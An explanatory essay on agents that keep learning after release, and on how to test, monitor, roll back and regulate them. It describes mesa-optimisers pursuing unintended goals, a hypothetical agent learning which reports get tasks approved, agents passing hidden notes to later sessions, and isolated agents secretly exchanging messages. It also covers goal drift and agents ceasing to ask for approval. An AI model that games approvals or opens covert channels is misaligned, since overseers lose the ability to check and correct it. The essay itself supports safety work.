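The model was mostly imitating what it had seen. Showing it ten earlier attempts raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Adding the true scores lowered the share to 30.5%, and telling the model not to imitate repeated failures left the share at about 30%. Even the worst attempt, shown with its low score, reappeared in 2.5% of answers, compared with 0.7% when the model hadn't seen it.

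This suggests that a database agent shouldn't keep the full record of a bad deletion, even if it is labeled "failed", because the record may make the agent more likely to repeat the mistake. A short lesson may be safer. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the attempts with a summary of what had gone wrong, the extra copying disappeared.

The two studies used different models and prompts, and Kwon and colleagues didn't test very large models, so scores may matter more in some systems than in others. Song and colleagues also found signs of the scores inside Qwen3-32B. They examined attention heads, the parts of the network that select earlier text to draw on, and found that attention varied with the score in 29% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Someone testing for dangerous abilities doesn't need to know what causes the improvement, because in both studies a model that failed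 at first could succeed later in the same context.

Researchers now train this ability on purpose. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper. The models played each game three times with the earlier attempts in view, and the reward was the number of successes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a similar method in which the agent also writes reflections between attempts. Lin and colleagues then froze the weights and tested an 8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of game it had never trained on. These are its success rates at the third attempt:

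| Game | No extra training | Trained on single attempts | Trained across three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

In a comparison of models of different sizes, the benefit of size was greatest at the third attempt. At the first attempt it was modest, and the largest model sometimes did worse, perhaps because it was using that attempt to gather information. A test that allowed only one attempt would have missed most of the difference.

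These were short games with clear results. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports that leading models still fall short when their instructions are incomplete and they have to adapt to a new environment as they go.

### When the learner has a different aim

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a reason to worry about algorithms that arise inside a network. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search.

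Training is an optimiser that searches for good weights. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, that network is called a **mesa-optimiser**. The developer chooses the training objective but doesn't directly choose the network's own objective, which only has to produce good results during training.

Suppose a developer rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things get the same score. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, the second agent goes to the chairs, perhaps very competently. If it can also learn in context, practice would presumably make it better at finding chairs.

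A database agent might similarly aim to get its tasks marked as complete, even though the developer wanted it to delete the right records. The two aims give the same results as long as someone checks every deletion. If the checks stop after release, the agent could learn which reports get a task approved, whether or not it deleted the right records.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument is theoretical. They say that researchers understand very little about when training produces mesa-optimisers, and they don't claim that every capable network is one. They also assume that internal search leads to coherent aims, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

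### The dispute over Botvinick's results

A forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, took the work on recurrent networks as tentative evidence that mesa-optimisation is hard to avoid. Botvinick, one of Wang's co-authors, was then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. According to the post, his group hadn't set out to build a system that learns how to learn. They concluded that this takes only a system with memory, reinforcement learning that trains its weights, and a series of similar tasks. Many language-model agents probably meet these conditions.

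The post also summarises a 2018 paper in which Wang and colleagues compared such networks with the brain. They trained a network on a task in which monkeys had to track which picture was currently most likely to earn them juice. Some of its units seemed to represent how much reward to expect, much like neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The network also kept improving after the team froze its weights.

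Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was basic reinforcement learning theory. An agent that can't see which option is best has to use what it has observed so far, so any policy that does well on these tasks must learn in some sense. He accepted that learning took place in the activations, but objected that readers were treating an expected result as important new evidence.

A commenter also objected that the network could be solving such a task internally with a simple rule, like usually choosing the picture that had recently earned the most reward. In Harlow's task, keeping a picture if it was rewarded and otherwise switching would produce the whole learning curve without any search or inner objective. Hubinger also disagreed with the post's interpretation, even though he is lead author on the mesa-optimisation paper.

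But the simple rule doesn't explain everything. In one of the 2016 tests, the network gave more weight to recent results when payouts changed quickly than when they changed slowly. One reply in the discussion cites research suggesting that these networks keep the statistics an ideal learner would need. That is more sophisticated learning, but it still isn't evidence of a separate goal. Kwon and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because their model's success rate rose as if it were learning from rewards even when the rewards were false.

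### Notes and messages in unexpected places

An agent can carry information past the end of a session without an unusual learning algorithm, as long as it can write somewhere that a later session will read. Suppose a database agent adds the comment "Skip the accounting check, it always times out" to a table. The administrator clears the agent's memory store that evening, but next month's session reads the comment with the rest of the table's description and skips the check. The same thing could happen through a log, a file name or a reply on a support ticket.

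Agents that work at the same time can also influence each other this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a security evaluation in July.

Information can even pass through people. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that encouraged users to bring up the same persona in other chats. Some users also shared "seed prompts", pieces of text that help others produce the persona.

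To find such channels, a designer can list every place an agent can write and check which other sessions, agents or people read from it. The designer should close the channels the work doesn't need and keep records of the rest. If two agents are meant to work independently, they should have separate folders and accounts, because telling them not to communicate leaves the shared folder open.

### Whether an agent's goals could change

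The post on continual learning also argues that experience after release could change an agent's goals, and describes three ways this might happen.

One risk of learning after release is uncontrolled generalisation. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, a system that learns from its work is in effect training to do well at whatever job it has. The post compares this with people paid by the billable hour, who may become less honest about how they spend their time. It also cites an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. An agent trained on such work might become more deceptive in other work too.

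Researchers have found weaker safeguards after ordinary use, which fits the first step of this argument. But they measured only behaviour, and an agent that refuses less often because of its notes doesn't necessarily have a new goal.

An agent can also learn through reflection. It may have to compare its goals when they conflict or when its instructions don't cover a situation. Suppose a company wants its database agent both to protect customers' privacy and to keep whatever the auditor might need. The agent could settle a difficult case by deciding that privacy always comes first. If it saves that conclusion, it will also apply the rule to later cases where the company would have chosen differently.

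The post predicts that some agents will go further and replace many specific values with a simpler, broader one, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. This could be an improvement or a disaster. The post gives no example of a deployed agent whose goals changed in this way. It acknowledges that other researchers doubt agents will question their goals at all, because an agent can think hard about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing.

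Goals could also spread between copies that share a memory store or the same weight updates. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that some goals are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants lasting influence, unlike one that only wants to finish today's task, has a reason to pass its goal on to later copies. So far, the evidence of personas spreading comes mainly from cases in which people passed the text along. Agents already share instruction files, which shows that personas could spread directly between them, but not that they do.

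There are three reasons to doubt the more alarming predictions. Training that gives a model a stable character may keep its goals steady as it continues to learn. According to the post, companies are fairly unlikely to offer the public a system that can change without limit in ways nobody can read, though such systems will probably appear as open-source software and perhaps inside the companies. Learning can spread caution as well as bad habits, as it seems to have done among the agents on Moltbook.

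Learning after release could also help with safety. Developers may be able to correct a bad tendency soon after it appears, and an honest agent that remembers what it did last month can explain its actions better than one that has lost the record of them.

Uncontrolled generalisation seems the most pressing of the three concerns, because companies already train on user feedback and some of that training has rewarded the wrong behaviour. The predictions about reflection depend much more on what future systems will be like.

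### A test for hidden learning

A tester can look for unplanned learning without knowing how it works:

1. Choose a kind of task that is new to the system and that a program can mark. Set it up in an isolated copy of the working environment.
2. Start 100 fresh copies of the agent, each in its own environment. Have each make 50 attempts, with feedback after every one, and let it keep whatever it has learned.
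3. Plot the share of copies that succeed at each attempt.
4. Repeat the test with another 100 copies, but clear the context, the memory store and any files the agent has written before every attempt.

The results might look like this (the figures are hypothetical):

| Condition | Success at the first attempt | Success at the fiftieth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept | 20% | 65% |
| Memory cleared each time | 20% | 20% |

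An ordinary test before release would have shown a 20% success rate. If the company requires extra safeguards for any system that succeeds more than half the time, it would have released this one without them. With 100 copies, the margin of error is about eight percentage points at 20% and nine at 65%, so chance can't explain the rise.

If success still climbs to, say, 40% when the tester clears the memory, some information is probably surviving. The tester should look for a file that the reset missed, a message from another copy, or a change to the environment that makes the next attempt easier. Success may also climb because the later tasks are easier, which the tester can rule out by giving each copy the tasks in a different random order.

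The plot should show success at each attempt separately. An agent that never learns and succeeds on 20% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in 50, so a count of tasks "solved within 50 attempts" can make luck look like learning. A run with random feedback would show whether the agent needs accurate scores to improve or only needs to see its earlier attempts.

An agent that shows no improvement over 50 attempts may still improve over 500, so the test should allow about as much practice as the agent will get in use.

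## Testing and controlling a system that keeps changing

Practice before release can't give an agent the experience it will get from real users, so a test at release describes only the system's starting point. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant that adjusts its weights in response to users' reactions. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to comply whenever someone objects. Six months later, it no longer refuses reliably, and the original test results are out of date.

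A system's safeguards can go out of date in the same way. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers tune their monitoring programs on the released version. Once the system has learned, a monitor may raise alarms about tasks the system now handles correctly and miss mistakes the system didn't make before.

Testing after every change would solve this, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. Testing can also change the system, because if learning stays on during a test, the system may learn how to pass tests. A tester should therefore test a copy with learning switched off, then discard the copy.

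### Testing many possible histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release. They want to know what kinds of behaviour it could develop, how likely each is, and where a particular copy is heading. For the database agent, their method might look like this (the numbers are hypothetical):

1. Testers start 200 copies of the agent, each in its own simulated company.
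2. Each copy does a simulated year of work. Testers write some of the requests, simulated administrators react to what the agent does, and in some runs the agent chooses its own next task.
3. At the end of every simulated month, the testers pause learning and run the same 300 **probes**, short tasks with known right answers. Some of them check whether the agent still asks before deleting records that another program may read.
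4. The testers turn learning back on and continue.
5. They use the results to train a **predictive monitor**, a model that looks at an agent's present state and its likely next inputs, and forecasts how its behaviour will change.

Suppose most simulated agents that received 20 approvals in a row stopped asking for approval within two months. The monitor could then flag a real agent after its fifteenth approval in a row, while the agent still asks every time.

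This would take 720,000 probes, so a program has to mark them, and the method is still a proposal. The closest example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context. That example covers a single session, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a year of notes or retraining. An agent may also recognise the simulation and behave differently in it.

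### Why forecasts can fail

A forecast of how a system will change is useful only if small differences between two copies of the system stay small. Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but small measurement errors grow until a long-range forecast is worthless. Learning systems may have the same problem. If the difference between two copies doubles every ten sessions, a difference of 0.001 grows to more than 1 after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 sessions.

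A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, called **attractors**, and simulated runs may reveal only some of them. A database agent might end up never asking its administrator anything, or asking about everything. Either habit can reinforce itself, because the agent's notes affect what it does next and therefore what it writes down. If one run in 1,000 leads to an agent that never asks, there is an 82% chance that 200 simulated runs will miss it.

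Tests can show that a system has a hidden attractor or is too sensitive to forecast, and a single pair of diverging runs can be enough to show the sensitivity. But no number of well-behaved runs can rule out either problem. Attackers make both problems worse because they can search for unusual inputs that ordinary users never send.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to prefer designs that avoid these problems. For example, an update rule might make copies more alike over time. A system might stop accumulating experience once forecasts become unreliable, or use a **circuit-breaker** that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer predict what comes next.

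Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that these problems may be unavoidable for any general-purpose learning system, but say that only experiments can settle the question. They argue that output filters may not be enough, because a filter may miss abilities the system has acquired since release, or catch them too late. Developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what they could become, but they learn little from this about what a particular copy will experience. Users also already build agents that no developer could have tested in advance, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider part of the same problem.

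These replies make a good case for running the experiments, but they don't show that anyone will be able to forecast behaviour reliably. A designer therefore also needs to control each update.

### Releasing an update in steps

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent may suggest changes to itself but may not decide whether to keep them. The following procedure combines his method with ordinary practice in software releases:

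1. **Collect.** The system records new experience, including where each item came from.
2. **Filter.** Programs remove private data, planted instructions and unreliable feedback, and a person reviews anything that would weaken a check.
3. **Apply to a copy.** The developer makes the change in a copy and then freezes it, so that the version under test is the version that users will get.
4. **Test.** The developer runs the copy on fresh cases, with pass marks set beforehand. If someone uses the results to improve the update, the next test needs new cases.
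5. **Release to a few.** In a **canary release**, a small share of users gets the update. An agent that can change records may need to start in *shadow mode*, where it receives real requests but nobody carries out its proposed actions.
6. **Watch.** The developer compares these users with others who still have the old version.
7. **Widen or roll back.** The update goes to more users or the old version returns.

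The test in step 4 should cover each kind of task separately. *ESCROW* (2026), a method for maintaining business agents, sets a minimum pass rate for every category. If an agent passes 90% of deletion tasks and the designer tolerates a relative loss of 5%, the minimum is 85.5%. An update that lowers the rate to 80% then fails, no matter how much it improves the agent's customer lists. The guarantee covers only the cases in the test, so developers should keep adding cases from real incidents, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

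Lonkar compares an update's job performance with that of the current version, but compares its safeguards with those of a fixed earlier version, because many small losses could otherwise add up. Losses can still accumulate if a developer replaces the fixed version, even though each replacement has to be tested against the one before it. If each replacement may be one percentage point worse than the last, and the current version may be two points worse than the fixed one, the system can be five points worse than the original after three replacements. Comparing updates with a fixed version is not yet standard. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, compares successive updates with the starting version, which three earlier driving benchmarks did not do.

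Experiments with robots suggest why updates should be tested before release. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) inserted three harmful updates into each of four runs. One version of the system installed every update, then undid it if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught all three harmful updates in three runs and none in the fourth, where each drop stayed within 15%. Testing before release did better, though the researchers had made the updates bad enough that the test was almost certain to reject them.

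A moving baseline like this one can also miss a slow decline. If every round lowered performance by 5%, the rule would never trigger, even though performance would be 40% lower after ten rounds.

The test itself can also be wrong. Lonkar simulated a grader that scored updates too generously, so that harmful ones looked helpful. With an ordinary test, at least one harmful update got through in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. When Lonkar compared the grader with a more trustworthy one on separate cases and subtracted the difference, none got through. But with 5,000 cases for each of the two comparisons, the corrected test accepted only about two thirds of the useful updates. It needed 20,000 cases for each to accept them all. The simulation involved no real agent, and few companies could run so many cases for every update.

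*When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) warns that a test strict enough to reject every update will let no harmful ones through, but the system will learn nothing. Designers should therefore also count how many useful updates the test rejects.

### When to stop, and who decides

Lonkar wants every canary release to have a stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. For the database agent, the designer might set these rules:

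| What happens | Automatic response | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes an irreversible action without the required approval | Every copy returns to the old version | A named safety officer |
| Failures pass the limit set before release | Every copy returns to the old version | The person responsible for releases |
| The monitor can no longer predict an agent's behaviour | That agent stops learning but keeps working | The agent's administrator |
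| There is too little evidence to judge | The release stays at its present size | The person responsible for releases |

Stopping a release should be automatic, because a person may be asleep or reluctant to interrupt a popular feature. Restarting it should require a person who didn't build the update and has less reason to want it released. Anyone on duty should also be able to stop a release early without first proving that something is wrong.

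The canary copies shouldn't learn during the trial, since they would no longer match the version that passed the test. But the trial then can't show how the update will affect later learning, so that has to be tested with simulated histories.

The developer should also practise returning to the old version. If the update reorganised the memory store, the old version may be unable to read it.

### How many probes a test needs

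An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of passing 300 independent probes without a failure. If an agent does pass all 300, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of probes, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes.

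Detecting a change takes more. If the failure rate rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of probes needed before the change, and again after it, is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a rise from 1% to 3%, the number of probes needed each time is 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765. A slightly more exact formula gives 770. With 770 probes each time, the tester would expect about 8 failures before the change and 23 after. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 probes each time.

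A developer who has measured the released version very precisely can use fewer probes later. If the starting rate is known to be 1%, about 340 new probes are enough to detect a rise to 3%.

The same formula shows how long a canary release should last. To detect a rise in serious mistakes from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 3 in 1,000, the developer needs about 7,800 tasks with each version. If 100 agents have the update and each does 20 tasks a day, the trial takes about four days. Agents with the old and new versions should work on the same days, because the tasks may be changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that shifting data can distort such comparisons and may also have damaged the update.

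These numbers assume that the probes are independent. If 770 probes come from 77 conversations, ten from each, and results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the probes provide only as much information as about 405 independent ones.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting a rise has about a 73% chance of doing so at least once a year. Similarly, an agent that keeps submitting bad updates will eventually get one through by luck. Lonkar addresses this by allowing a smaller chance of error for each successive update, so later updates need more evidence. With a total allowance of 5%, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the total never exceeds 5% however many updates follow.

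### When every user has a different copy

If 10,000 customers each have an agent with its own memory store, running 770 probes on every agent would take 7.7 million probes per round. Testing a sample would take fewer, but the average result can look safe even when some agents are dangerous.

Suppose 2% of the copies fail half the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 1%, the same as if every copy failed once in a hundred tasks. One probe on each of 300 copies can't distinguish these cases. Running 20 probes on each copy can, because a bad copy would fail about ten and the others none. A sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one bad copy.

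If 300 randomly chosen copies all pass, up to 1% of the 10,000 copies, or 100, may still be bad. The developer should also test copies that are more likely to cause harm, such as those whose notes mention approvals, that have changed most since release, or that have access to irreversible actions. The developer still needs the random sample to estimate the average, because these higher-risk copies aren't representative.

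Testing a single shared update is much easier than testing what each agent learns separately, which is an argument for central learning. If agents must learn separately, the developer can reduce the problem by limiting what the agents' notes can affect, for example by having a separate program enforce the rules for deletion.

### Undoing what a system has learned

Suppose a database agent wrote "the administrator always approves" in March, and the administrator finds the note in June. She can delete it, but its content may remain in summaries, or in later notes based on the work the agent did without asking. Ding and colleagues add that some memory systems only make old notes less likely to appear in a search, so a suitable request can still retrieve them.

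If what the system learned is stored in its weights, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint to remove it and retrain on whatever was worth keeping.

Neither method corrects decisions the agent has already made. Finding the affected decisions requires a log of which notes were in the agent's context each time it acted. Suppose the log lists 60 deletions made with the bad note in context. The administrator can restore the items that were only hidden and tell the people affected by the other deletions. The log doesn't prove that the note caused any of the deletions, but a tester can rerun each case in an isolated copy without the note and see whether the agent would have asked first. If the agent learned through a weight update instead, there is no such list, so every deletion since the update is suspect.

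| Operation | What it requires | What existing systems can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a note and everything derived from it | A record of where each note and summary came from | People can delete notes in many products, but derived copies often survive |
| Restore earlier weights | A saved checkpoint | A developer can do this if it keeps old versions, but loses everything learned since |
| Find decisions based on a bad note | A log of the notes behind each action | Almost none do this |

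Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and some of those systems only restore a stored fact or reverse part of a task. Some memory systems can save and restore their state but don't connect it to the actions that followed. The easier operations are available in some systems. For example, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) names Prime Intellect's Prime Agent as a system that shows its update history and can roll updates back. Ding and colleagues' survey covers research rather than commercial products, so companies may have better tools that they haven't described.

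A company that can't yet trace its agent's decisions can start by logging the identifier of every note the agent retrieves. The log takes little storage, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

### Rules for planned changes

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for longer than most other regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a **predetermined change control plan** when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

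Suppose a company sells a program that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the program still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. Using the program to look for tumours would probably need a new application. The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. The guidance is advice rather than binding law, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

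The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The article therefore allows for systems that are still developing while in use, although much of the Act fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's argument that current rules assume a clear line between development and use.

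Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system that learns only from the people it selected gets no data on whether rejecting the others was a mistake.

Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells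 considers it unclear how the Act fits with existing medical device law for devices that keep learning.

Both sets of rules work best when a manufacturer knows what will change. The maker of a general-purpose agent can't list everything that thousands of users will teach it. The maker could instead commit to limits, such as safeguards that no update may weaken and tests that every update must pass. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept such a plan, and many agents, including one that tidies a customer database, would probably not count as high-risk.

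For those agents, the developers' own safety frameworks matter more. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment when a major change makes earlier findings no longer apply, or when a small update proves unexpectedly capable. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required one after improvements equivalent to six months of fine-tuning. These triggers depend on what the developer does, so launching a memory feature could count as a major change, but the notes that one customer's agent collects over the following year probably wouldn't. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market pressure to lead some developers, but not all, to build systems that can be tested as they learn.
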